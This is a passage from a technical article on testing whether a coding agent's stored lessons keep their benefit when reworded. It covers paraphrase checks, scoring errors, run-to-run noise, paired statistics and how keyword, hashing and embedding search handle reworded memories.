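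Shortening a text causes a similar problem. Wahle and colleagues cut "Your task is to generate a headline" to "Generate a headline", and the score rose from 0.60 to 0.67. This cut removes no information, but many cuts do. For example, the lesson about tests might naturally be shortened to "Test before submitting", which leaves out that the test should be short, reproduce the bug and pass. If the agent does worse with the short version, the cause could be the new words, the lower word count or the missing advice. The same ambiguity arises when an agent condenses its own skill files.

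Length alone may not matter much. Wahle and colleagues found almost no correlation between a change in an instruction's length and the score, although this overall result can hide effects that cancel out across tasks. To test wording, a rewrite should contain every piece of advice in the original and be about as long. A shortened version should be tested as a separate condition, alongside a longer version with the same reduced content.

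### Checking the rewordings

Simple software checks can catch some mistakes. *What Makes a Good Paraphrase* (2023) describes a score based on how many numbers, dates and names appear in exactly the same form in both texts. This would flag a threshold that changed from 30 to 60, but it would also wrongly flag "one minute" in place of "60 seconds". It would miss a change from "before" to "after".

Similarity scores look like a more general solution. BERTScore, one of the best known, uses a language model called BERT to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. If the original has token vectors a₁ to aₘ and the rewording has b₁ to bₙ, the score is calculated as follows, where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors:

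P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is high when everything in the rewording has a close match in the original, R is high when everything in the original has a close match in the rewording, and F combines the two. Because the method compares vectors rather than spellings, it matches synonyms that a count of shared words would miss.

Averaging also means that changing one word barely lowers the score, even if it reverses the meaning. The lesson about tests has 18 words, each treated here as one token. If somebody changes "passes" to "fails", the two words have a similarity of 0.8, and the other 17 match perfectly, the score is (17 + 0.8)/18, or about 0.99. A faithful rewrite in which every word matches at 0.8 scores only 0.8, so the sentence with the wrong advice looks like the better paraphrase.

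BERT-based similarity scores can stay high when a rewording changes the meaning. The original paper, *BERTScore* (2019), reports high similarity for a translation with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday", and notes that the method has difficulty detecting factual errors. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which BERT-based scores stayed high when one sentence negated the other, in sharp disagreement with human judges. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) predicts the same problem for the Czech sentences "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", and uses a language model as a judge instead.

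There is no universal passing score either, because BERTScore depends on the underlying model and may be less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text (*Rethinking Communication Metrics*, 2026). Similarity scores are still useful for sorting candidates. *What Makes a Good Paraphrase* combines several scores to remove candidates too close to the original or too far from it, then has a linguist evaluate the rest.

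*When Protection Overrides Consequences* uses a more complete procedure. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each of the study's 285 dilemmas once, in sessions separate from the test. Its instructions were to keep the person or animal, the object, the setting, the physical conditions, all numbers and times, and the two possible actions in their original order. They also prohibited additions that could influence the choice, such as new hazards, moral rules or a third option.

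Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each rewrite with its original, without access to each other's verdicts. They judged separately whether the meaning was the same, the task's constraints were intact, the English was natural, and the wording had changed substantially. The last criterion keeps out near-copies, which would pass any test of meaning and make the tested models look robust. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either model rejected it on any criterion. They did not repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep. Of the 285 rewrites, 262 remained. The researchers read 50 of these and found no change of meaning.

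If those 50 were a random sample, the true share of faulty rewrites could still be as high as about 6%, or roughly 15 of the 262. GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the four models that answered the reworded dilemmas. Its veto may have removed rewrites that it was especially likely to misread, which would make it look slightly steadier than it is.

The test found no reliable shift in the models' choices, but it doesn't rule out sizeable effects. The 95% interval for the change in how often GLM 5.3 Flash chose the person or animal runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 9.1. For Jev 1.13, a model built to choose between fixed options, the interval runs from a fall of 22.3 points to a rise of 9.8.

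One rewrite per item can be enough for a benchmark with hundreds of items, because the peculiarities of single rewrites may partly cancel out. With only one lesson and one rewrite, the result depends on the peculiarities of that rewrite. The five AlienBench alternatives produced averages from 4.3 to 6.5, so a tester who had written only one of them could have found almost no effect of wording or a large one. Testing a single memory therefore requires several rewordings at each degree, and the tester should discard the faulty ones before running the agent so that the scores can't influence the decision.

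## Scoring the answers and measuring what survives

The tester runs the agent with each valid rewording and compares the scores. A lower score may mean the rewording lost some of the benefit, but scoring errors and chance can produce the same drop.

### Scoring rules that miss correct answers

A scoring rule that accepts only one form of the right answer can make a harmless change of form look like a loss of ability. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks to measure how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from such rules. They had GPT-4o write 12 templates to put around each benchmark's questions. The templates differed in the instruction, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the way they asked for the answer, but the questions stayed the same.

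One traditional method of scoring multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what it would write. Hua and colleagues compared this method with using a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the written response, and decides whether the response is right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the traditional method gave Gemma-2 scores from 25% (about the same as guessing among four options) to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the average was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

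Scoring doesn't always require a judge, as long as it recognizes a correct answer in whatever form the model gives it. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the researchers' rule-based scorer simplified expressions and recognized equivalent ones, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

Scoring code by running it avoids most of the problem. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) scores programs by running them on a fixed set of numerical inputs, without text matching or a judge. A tester can score the bug-fixing agent the same way, by running tests the agent hasn't seen.

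Rigid scoring can also make a method seem to help when it doesn't. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) re-examines the gains of an earlier method on a test where models had to put their answer in a LaTeX box within 50 tokens. Sometimes a model copied the placeholder word "ANSWER" into the box, and sometimes it reasoned in prose and ran out of tokens before it reached the box. All of the method's gains on that test came from fixing these two failures.

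A supplied memory could also raise the score through formatting alone. If a stored note includes an answer in the expected format, the model may copy that format without solving any more problems. A rewording that drops the format would then lower the score and seem to remove the benefit of the note's advice, even though the advice had never helped.

### When rewording changes the format of the answer

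In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury scored the answer separately from its format. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and had to return the category and some supporting phrases in JSON, a format that other programs can read. The researchers ran the original prompt and three paraphrases three times each.

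Qwen2.5-7B's responses contained readable JSON 99% of the time with the original prompt but only 31% of the time with one of the paraphrases. The model still chose the same category for 94% of the articles. Scores would therefore fall sharply if only valid JSON counted, but barely change if the category counted wherever it appeared in the response. Chance doesn't explain the drop in readable JSON, because the original prompt gave consistent results on this measure across all three runs for 98% of articles.

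Some of this sensitivity to wording may come from a requirement that two of the paraphrases dropped. In the prompts, which the paper prints in full, the original and one paraphrase require the supporting phrases to be a "list". The other two paraphrases ask for three phrases but omit that word, and these are the two that broke Qwen2.5's output. In the paper's example of a malformed response, the model wrote the three phrases without the brackets that make them a list. The dropped requirement can't explain everything, since LLaMA-3-8B produced readable JSON 96% of the time with one of the paraphrases that omit "list" and only 28% of the time with the one that includes it.

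Olmo-3-7B looks like an exception because its categories changed too, but the rewording may have had little to do with the changes. Its categories after rewording matched those from the original prompt for only 20 to 35% of articles. Even when the researchers ran the original prompt three times, all three runs gave the same category for only 34% of articles.

*Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) found that rewording a prompt often made models lose the correct answer as well as the requested format. The study tested five small models on 150 questions, each with five rewordings. Where the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the rewordings often led the models to reply in conversational prose. Only about 22% of these replies contained the correct label as a whole word. A more lenient judge might accept a few more that expressed the label in other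 words, but would probably still mark most of the prose replies wrong.

Testers can avoid confusing the two kinds of change by scoring them separately. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) does this for five families of instructions about output format, using 140,000 responses. It measures the range across families of both accuracy and the share of responses that software can parse. For the coding agent, a tester could record whether the agent submits a patch that can be applied, and then whether the patch fixes the bug. Losing the format matters much more when another program has to read the answer than when a person does.

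### Judges are sensitive to wording too

A judge's verdicts can depend on the wording of its own prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using five models as judges. Each judge scored the same material with an original judging prompt and four paraphrases of it. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance.

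When the judges repeated the task with an unchanged prompt, kappa was 0.89. With paraphrased prompts, it fell to 0.69 for judging whether an answer follows from the evidence provided, 0.47 for judging whether an answer is correct, and 0.28 for rating open-ended responses. Human annotators given the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for simple right-or-wrong verdicts, because the correctness judges gave marks from 1 to 5 and Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Kappa also varied widely by judge. On correctness, it was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL.

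Hua and colleagues' results were mostly stable when they changed the judge from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-4o-mini. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash itself. Its standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers.

In a rewording test, the same judge should use the same prompt in every condition, without seeing the memory or knowing which version the agent received. Errors that are equally common in every condition then partly cancel out when the tester subtracts one score from another. A judge's preference for one style won't cancel out if a reworded memory changes the style of the agent's answers, so someone should check a sample of verdicts from each condition by hand. Combining verdicts from several judging prompts also helps. Subasic and colleagues added prompts selectively and got 86% of the robustness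 of five prompts at about twice the cost of one.

### Different wordings compared with repeated runs

Even perfect scoring will record changes that the rewording didn't cause, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The noise floor is how much answers change when nothing relevant has changed. A tester can measure it by running the same prompt repeatedly or by making edits that shouldn't affect the answer.

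Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured both kinds of change question by question. They define a question's accessibility as the probability that a model answers it correctly under a randomly chosen valid wording. If a model answers correctly with 4 of 5 wordings, the estimated accessibility is 0.8. A model's accessibility profile consists of the accessibilities of all the questions in a benchmark.

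Two summaries of the profile are especially useful. If question i has accessibility Aᵢ and there are N questions, then for k randomly chosen wordings:

Access@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − Aᵢ)ᵏ]

Reliable@k = (1/N) Σ Aᵢᵏ

One wording fails with probability 1 − Aᵢ, so all k fail with probability (1 − Aᵢ)ᵏ. Access@k is the chance that at least one of the k wordings succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary average.

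Suppose two versions of the coding agent each solve 50% of tasks on average. The first solves half the tasks however people word them and never solves the others. The second solves every task, but only with half of the wordings. With five wordings per task, the first has an Access@5 and a Reliable@5 of 50%, while the second has an Access@5 of 97% and a Reliable@5 of 3%. If a test suite catches bad fixes and the user can rephrase and try again, the second agent is much better, but if nobody checks the fixes, the first is.

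Such differences also occur between real models. On MMLU, the average accessibility of LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B was within 0.1 points, but LLaMA-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, Reliable@5 and Access@5 ranked the models in opposite orders about half the time.

To check whether these differences came only from randomness in the answers, Faghih and colleagues gave four models questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording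 was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on a set of factual questions where it got only about 1% right, which left little room for its answers to differ in correctness.

Setting a model to choose the most likely token at every step does not remove the noise. When the researchers repeated such runs with the same wording, 0.2% to 4.9% of outcomes changed, probably because of small differences in how the hardware and software do the calculations. Rewording changed up to 16.4% of outcomes.

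A tester who only repeats the original wording of a lesson would overestimate how reliably it helps people who phrase it differently. With five attempts per question, using five wordings instead of one lowered the chance that all five attempts would succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points and raised the chance that at least one would succeed by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

### Why stable averages and changing answers are compatible

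Differences in method may explain why these results seem to contradict Hua and colleagues, who conclude that modern models are more robust to wording than people had believed. Hua and colleagues changed the template around each question, while Faghih and colleagues changed the question itself. Hua and colleagues also looked mainly at averages and rankings, which barely change when a new template corrects some answers and spoils about as many others. Faghih and colleagues found stable rankings too, since ranking models by accuracy on the original wording gave nearly the same order as ranking them by average accessibility.

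Hua and colleagues' human check shows that individual answers did change. For each benchmark, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. Correctness was the same with every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The researchers present this as high agreement, though correctness varied between templates for the other 27% of questions. Some of this variation may be noise, since the researchers ran each template only once. But the 73% includes questions that the model got wrong every time.

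The stable averages are reassuring when comparing models on a benchmark, but less so when testing a memory that helps with only a few tasks.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures consistency by how often a model's answers to several paraphrases agree with the most common answer, and points out that a model can be consistently wrong. An agent that ignores its memory will also be consistent, so a test has to measure both consistency and how much the memory helps.

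### Using paraphrases as the baseline

Repeated runs of the same prompt show how much answers vary without any edit. To tell whether a particular change of meaning had an effect, a tester also needs to know how much answers would change after any small edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that the right comparison is with a paraphrase.

One study swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where it should make no difference, and separately paraphrased one sentence of each question without changing the gender. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the gender swap and 14.1% of the time after the paraphrase. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% alone does not show gender bias. For a larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference was significant (p =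 0.04), but at 1.4 percentage points it was much smaller than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

The test works on pairs. For each question i, the researchers compute

Δᵢ = d(original, gender swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)

where d measures how far the model's probabilities for the answer options have moved. They mostly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. They then test whether the average of Δᵢ is greater than zero with a paired t-test, which divides the average by its standard error. Because each question is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between questions don't add noise. For rates of changed answers, they draw random samples of questions with replacement, always keeping both results for a question together, and count how often the gender swap fails to come out ahead.

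The paraphrases must be about as large as the edit they are compared with. In a separate experiment on medical triage, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that matched each gender swap in size. For one single-token swap, the paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

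The choice of baseline strongly affected the results. The triage experiment covered four kinds of edit, three questions and two models, for 24 combinations. In 14 of these, the answers changed more after the edit than between repeated runs. Twelve of those 14 differences were no longer significant when paraphrases were the baseline. For the largest edits, however, GPT-5.2 often couldn't write a paraphrase that changed as many tokens, so the paraphrases were imperfectly matched to the edits.

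The method can still detect strong effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models they tested changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. A tester who only counts changed answers can easily miss a weaker effect. In another experiment, changing a biography's gender to female made Qwen3-32B consistently less inclined to identify the person as a professor rather than a nurse. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because few of the shifts were large enough to change the final choice.

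### How many runs and how many wordings

A tester who runs each wording once can't tell whether a low score comes from the wording or from an unlucky run. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated these sources by asking 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They used 10 prompts and ran each prompt 100 times on each model. They then fitted the following equation to the scores:

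Score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the prompt + effect of that model with that prompt + variation between runs

With one run per prompt, nothing distinguishes the last two terms, and random variation can look like a prompt that suits one model badly.

The results depended heavily on the measure. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and differences between identical runs explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. The 36% does not measure the effect of rewording, because several of the prompts added new content, such as a creative persona or an instruction to avoid obvious ideas. Only one of the ten prompts was a simple change of phrasing. The figures for differences between runs are more relevant here, because they show that the noise floor on one measure is a poor guide to the noise floor on another, even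 for the same responses.

In a memory test, the tester has to divide a fixed number of runs among tasks, wordings and repetitions. Faghih and colleagues found that using two wordings on half of the questions takes the same amount of computation as one ordinary run and usually estimates the average just as well. They accepted errors of up to 5 points, which is good enough for describing a model but not for measuring a memory that adds 4 points. They also found that small benchmarks gave poor estimates. With 106 mathematics questions, the error was within 5 points for fewer than a third of models.

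### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 200 bug-fixing tasks and a lesson that has already passed the placebo and mismatched-memory controls. The agent attempts every task once without the lesson, once with its original wording and once with each of five valid rewordings.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Score | Benefit | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80 | 40% | | |
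| Original lesson | 116 | 58% | 18 points | 100% |
| Rewording A | 110 | 55% | 15 points | 83% |
| Rewording B | 104 | 52% | 12 points | 67% |
| Rewording C | 114 | 57% | 17 points | 94% |
| Rewording D | 88 | 44% | 4 points | 22% |
| Rewording E | 106 | 53% | 13 points | 72% |

The rewordings add 12.2 points on average, so the mean retained benefit is 12.2/18, or 68%. The worst rewording retains 22%. A user with a randomly chosen phrasing can expect the average benefit but might get the worst.

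To find out how certain the drop for rewording D is, the tester compares the results task by task. Suppose that 40 tasks succeed with the original and fail with D, and 12 tasks do the opposite. If b is the number of tasks lost, c the number gained and n the total, the drop and its standard error are

Drop = (b − c)/n = (40 − 12)/200 = 14 points

Standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(52 − 3.92)/200 ≈ 3.5 points

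The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 to 21 points. If the tester had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval would have been about 4 to 24 points.

Outcomes can also change when the original lesson is run again without rewording. Suppose this happens on 40 tasks, or one in five, which is about the rate that *One Run Is Not Enough* found for its agent. Rewording D changes 52 outcomes, which is not many more. But repeated runs should gain about as many tasks as they lose, while D loses 40 and gains only 12. This imbalance is much better evidence of a real loss than the number of changes.

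At that rate of change, run-to-run noise gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The scores for the five rewordings have a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Because variances add, noise accounts for about 5 of the 25 units of variance, or a fifth. Most of the spread probably comes from real differences between the rewordings, although five rewordings are too few to estimate the share precisely.

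### Why the worst case needs a fresh test

The tester singled out rewording D because it had the lowest score, but some of that low score is probably bad luck, since an unlucky rewording is more likely to come last. If all five rewordings were equally good, the lowest would still score about 2.6 points below their true level on average. With a benefit of 18 points, that alone would make the worst retained benefit look about 14 percentage points too low.

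Luck can't easily explain all of D's result, which is 8 points below the average of the five. If the tester widens the interval for D's 14-point drop to allow for five comparisons, it still excludes zero, running from about 5 to 23 points. D is therefore probably worse than the original, but the 14-point drop and the 22% are probably exaggerated.

The tester can remove the bias by running the original and rewording D again on new tasks and reporting those results instead. Repeating the old tasks helps less, because it only removes the luck of particular runs, and D may also have happened to do badly on these 200 tasks.

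Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best. A gap that large is unlikely to be mostly luck, but gaps between best and worst prompts aren't comparable between studies that tried different numbers of prompts.

### Small benefits and unclear differences

Retained benefit is also less precise than the percentages suggest, because errors in the original's score affect the denominator. Rewording B scores 52% and the original scores 58%, which gives a retained benefit of 67%. If the original's score were one point higher and B's one point lower, the retained benefit would be 58%. If the errors went the other way, it would be 76%. Such errors change the result more when the benefit is small.

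The tester can put an interval around the ratio by resampling tasks, as Yang, Levy and colleagues did for their rates of changed answers. The tester draws 200 tasks with replacement, keeping all the results for each task together, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the ratios gives the interval. When the benefit is small, some resamples will have a denominator close to zero and produce enormous or negative ratios. It is then better to report the difference in points instead of the ratio.

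A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Suppose rewording E, which scores 5 points below the original, loses 30 tasks and gains 20. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 12. It includes zero, so the drop is not significant, but it also includes a loss of two-thirds of the lesson's benefit. When Yang, Levy and colleagues find that a gender swap changes answers no more than a paraphrase does, they call the two indistinguishable and do not infer that gender has no effect.

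To show that a rewording is as good as the original, the tester has to decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable. The interval must then exclude any larger loss. If a rewording must keep at least 80% of the benefit, it can lose no more than 3.6 points. Rewording C doesn't meet this standard, even though it scores only one point below the original. If it loses 21 tasks and gains 19, its interval extends to a loss of 7 points. With the same one-point drop and the same rate of changed outcomes, the tester would need about 1,100 tasks to rule out a loss of more than 3.6 points.

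## Separating failed search from failed reading

The tester in the last example put each lesson directly into the agent's context. A deployed agent may have hundreds of stored lessons, and software searches them for the few that fit the task. If a rewording lowers the score, the search may have missed the lesson, or the model may have received it but made less use of it. These two failures need different fixes, but the final score alone can't show which one occurred.

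### How software searches for a memory

Suppose the agent begins a task with the plan "Find the bug in date parsing, write a fix and test it", and the software uses this plan as its query. The store contains the lesson about tests and, among other things, the note "Store every date in UTC and write the time zone next to it."

Keyword search ranks memories by the words they share with the query. The best-known formula is BM25, which adds up a score for every query word w that appears in memory m:

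BM25(q, m) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, m)(k + 1) / [f(w, m) + k(1 − b + b|m|/L)]

IDF(w) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)]

Here f(w, m) is the number of times the word appears in the memory, |m| is the memory's length and L is the average length. The constants k and b limit how much a memory's score rises from repeating a word or from being long. IDF gives rare words more weight. N is the number of memories, and n is the number that contain the word. In a store of 100 memories, a word found in five of them has a weight of 2.9, and a word found in 95 has a weight of 0.06.

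The original lesson shares "bug", "write", "fix" and "test" with the plan, while the UTC note shares only "date" and "write", so the lesson should rank higher. The full rewrite ("No patch goes out until you have built a small check that triggers the failure and seen it run cleanly") shares only "a", "the", "and" and "it" with the plan. These words have almost no weight in keyword search, so it returns the UTC note.

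Character-fragment hashing cuts each text into overlapping pieces of three characters, so "test" becomes "tes" and "est". A fixed calculation, the hash, assigns each piece to one of perhaps 256 positions in a list of numbers and adds or subtracts one there. The software compares the lists for the query and the memory by cosine similarity. The method needs no trained model and tolerates changed endings, because "testing" still contains "tes" and "est". But "bug" and "failure" share no fragment, so it also fails to match the full rewrite.

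Embedding search uses a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The software computes a vector for each memory when storing it and for the query when a task begins, then returns the memories whose vectors are closest to the query's. A check that triggers a failure means much the same as a test for a bug, so this method has a good chance of finding the full rewrite. It could still return the UTC note instead, because both that note and the plan are about dates.

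| Version of the lesson | Content words shared with the plan | Keyword search | Character fragments | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | bug, write, fix, test | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Synonyms | bug, write, fix, test | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Full rewrite | None | Misses it | Misses it | Probably finds it |
| Indirect description | None | Misses it | Misses it | Uncertain |

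Retrieval depends on the overlap between the query and the memory, so a new query can fail to retrieve a memory whose wording hasn't changed. If the plan were "Repair the date parser and check the result", keyword search would do better with the full rewrite, which contains "check", than with the original, which shares only function words with the plan.

### Inserting the memory by hand

To find out which stage caused a loss, the tester runs the system unchanged and then with the correct memory inserted by hand, using both the original and the reworded version. The inserted memory should have the same position, wrapper and neighbouring memories as it would after a successful search. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effects of changing these.

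Suppose the agent solves 40 of 100 tasks with no lesson, 52 with the original inserted by hand and 49 with the reworded version inserted by hand. When the software has to search, it finds the original on 90 tasks and the reworded version on 30. If the lesson helps equally often wherever the search finds it, and a failed search does neither good nor harm, the expected scores are:

Original, with search: 40 + 0.9 × 12 = 50.8

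Reworded, with search: 40 + 0.3 × 9 = 42.7

Rewording lowers the score by about eight tasks when the system has to search for the lesson, but by only three when the tester inserts it. Most of the loss therefore comes from the search. Repairing only the search would raise the reworded score by 5.4 tasks, to 48.1. Repairing only the reading would raise it by 0.9, because the agent would still rarely receive the lesson. Repairing both would raise it by 8.1, more than the two separate gains combined, so there is no single correct way to divide the loss between the stages.

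A failed search usually returns some other memory, which can still help. In the earlier example, a lesson from an unrelated task raised the score from 40 to 46, so a system can score respectably even when its search is failing. The tester should therefore also record how often the correct memory is among the results. This takes little compute, since it doesn't require running the agent on the tasks.

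### How much rewording hurts search

*Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) measured search alone, using a store of 16 records of past bugs for a coding agent. Every method ranked the right record first for all 24 original queries. But on 96 paraphrases of those queries, keyword search ranked the right record first 78.1% of the time and a hybrid method 80.2%.

The full search system did worst on the paraphrases, at 51.0%. Its scores were identical to those of the hybrid method with an added option to return nothing, so that option probably caused the loss. A measure that gives partial credit for lower-ranked records was only 52.1%, so most of the lost records were missing from the results rather than ranked lower. The option did help on 32 cases that resembled a stored bug but needed a different fix. The plain hybrid inserted a memory in all of them, while the version that could return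 nothing inserted none. A rule strict enough to reject misleading matches can also reject the right memory when the query uses new words. The tests did not include a language model, so they don't show how many repairs would have failed as a result.

Deng (2026), in *Entity-Collision*, reworded the stored memories instead of the queries. Deng designed the protocol to stop keyword search from succeeding through shared names. Each of 32 invented names has up to 16 memories of the form "[name] uses [answer] for [category]", which differ only in the answer. The question "what does [name] use for [category]?" shares the same words with all of them, so keyword search can only guess and, with 16 memories, should be right one time in 16. Deng then combined keyword scores in equal parts with hashing or embeddings and measured how much more often the right memory came first.

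The gains are somewhat hard to interpret because these templates don't show what in the question points to one answer rather than another. Still, comparing a single fixed sentence pattern with at least four paraphrased patterns per fact shows how much each method relied on the pattern. The figures below are for 16 competing memories. A gain of 0.05 means the right memory came first for five more questions per hundred.

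| Method and category | Gain, fixed pattern | Gain, varied patterns | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing, tools | +0.043 | +0.023 | 53% |
| Hashing, services | +0.057 | +0.037 | 65% |
| Embeddings (MiniLM), services | +0.104 | +0.105 | 101% |

Deng describes the hashing gain for tools as collapsing when the patterns vary, because its 95% interval then runs from −0.006 to +0.053, which includes zero. The gain for services shrank but stayed above zero. Deng attributes this to service names such as "aws" and "gcp" having more distinctive letter combinations than tool names such as "git" and "docker". This could matter because every part of a sentence adds to its list of fragments. With a fixed pattern, the surrounding words add the same fragments to every memory, so only the answers differ. When the patterns vary, the surrounding words differ too, and an answer needs unusual fragments to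 stand out.

This is plausible, but the evidence for a difference between tools and services is weak. The interval for services (+0.012 to +0.062) overlaps heavily with the one for tools. Also, "docker" isn't obviously less distinctive than "azure", another of the service names. The contrast between hashing and embeddings is much clearer.

The same contrast appears in less artificial data. On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, Deng found that embeddings put the right conversation first 24 to 32 points more often when it shared few words with the question, but made no detectable difference when it shared many. On LoCoMo, another set of conversations, adding MiniLM's embedding scores lowered accuracy on deliberately misleading questions by 8.7 points, because loosely similar passages displaced ones containing a distinctive word from the question. An agent looking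 for an exact error code or file name therefore has good reason to keep keyword search.

Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, reworded questions and left the stored entries alone. In their task, which comes before the search, a reader judges from a summary of the store whether it holds outdated information about the subject of a question. The summary lists the names of changed entries, such as "hiking_preference", but not their contents. The researchers rewrote 115 questions so that they shared no content word with any of the names.

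After the rewording left no words to match, word matching scored 0.50, the level of guessing. A lookup that compared embeddings lost only 0.02. Two smaller language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku 4.5, lost more than the embedding lookup, so having a language model read the list did not protect against rewording.

The loss of 0.02 probably understates the problem for a large store. The lists averaged 2.6 names, so they were easy to search. When the researchers padded them to 60 names and kept the original questions, the embedding lookup's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74. They did not test reworded questions on the long lists. The reworded questions were also vaguer than the originals, so missing information may account for some of the losses.

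### Finding a sentence inside the context

Inserting a memory by hand guarantees that it is in the context, but the model still has to pick it out. This is easy with a one-line lesson and a short bug report, but may not be with a long history. Shared words can help here too, partly because models contain attention heads that match words.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) hid a single sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell below half of their short-text scores.

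The questions are harder than paraphrases because they require an inference as well as a match in meaning. GPT-4o could make that inference, since its score on short texts was near-perfect. Accuracy largely recovered when the question shared words with the hidden sentence, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. A decoy sentence containing words from the question lowered accuracy.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports more recent scores for small open models. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

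The paper's own method uses the question to adjust how the model encodes word positions. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%, which suggests that at least some of the errors came from failing to locate the sentence. In another condition, the experimenters mark the relevant text in the context. This adds a step to the insert-by-hand test. If a model fails with the memory in its context but succeeds once someone marks it, it could use the memory but had trouble finding it.

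*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) adapts NoLiMa's material so that models have to cite the lines that support their answers. A model that answers correctly but cites an irrelevant line may have guessed, and a test that scores only the answer would count this as successful reading. The researchers score the answer and the citation separately and together, in texts of 10,000 to a million characters. For systems that search first, they also measure how often the search returns the necessary passages.

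Their conclusion that search is the bottleneck comes from a different set of questions, about news articles, whose answers each depend on two to four facts. Search found at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it found all of them. An agent whose memory is split across several notes could have the same problem, since a rewording only has to keep search from finding one of them.

The comparison falls short of a strict insert-by-hand test because the search had to choose from 609 articles, while the models that read without searching received every relevant article along with 20 others. The researchers acknowledge this difference. The news comparison also used only 50 questions. The researchers did not reword the stored passages, so the study shows where such systems lose information in general, but not where rewording harms them. The models also made errors in reading. They often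 cited only part of the evidence when they needed two sentences, and their citations became much less reliable when the text contradicted what they had learned in training.

### When the instruction decides what to store

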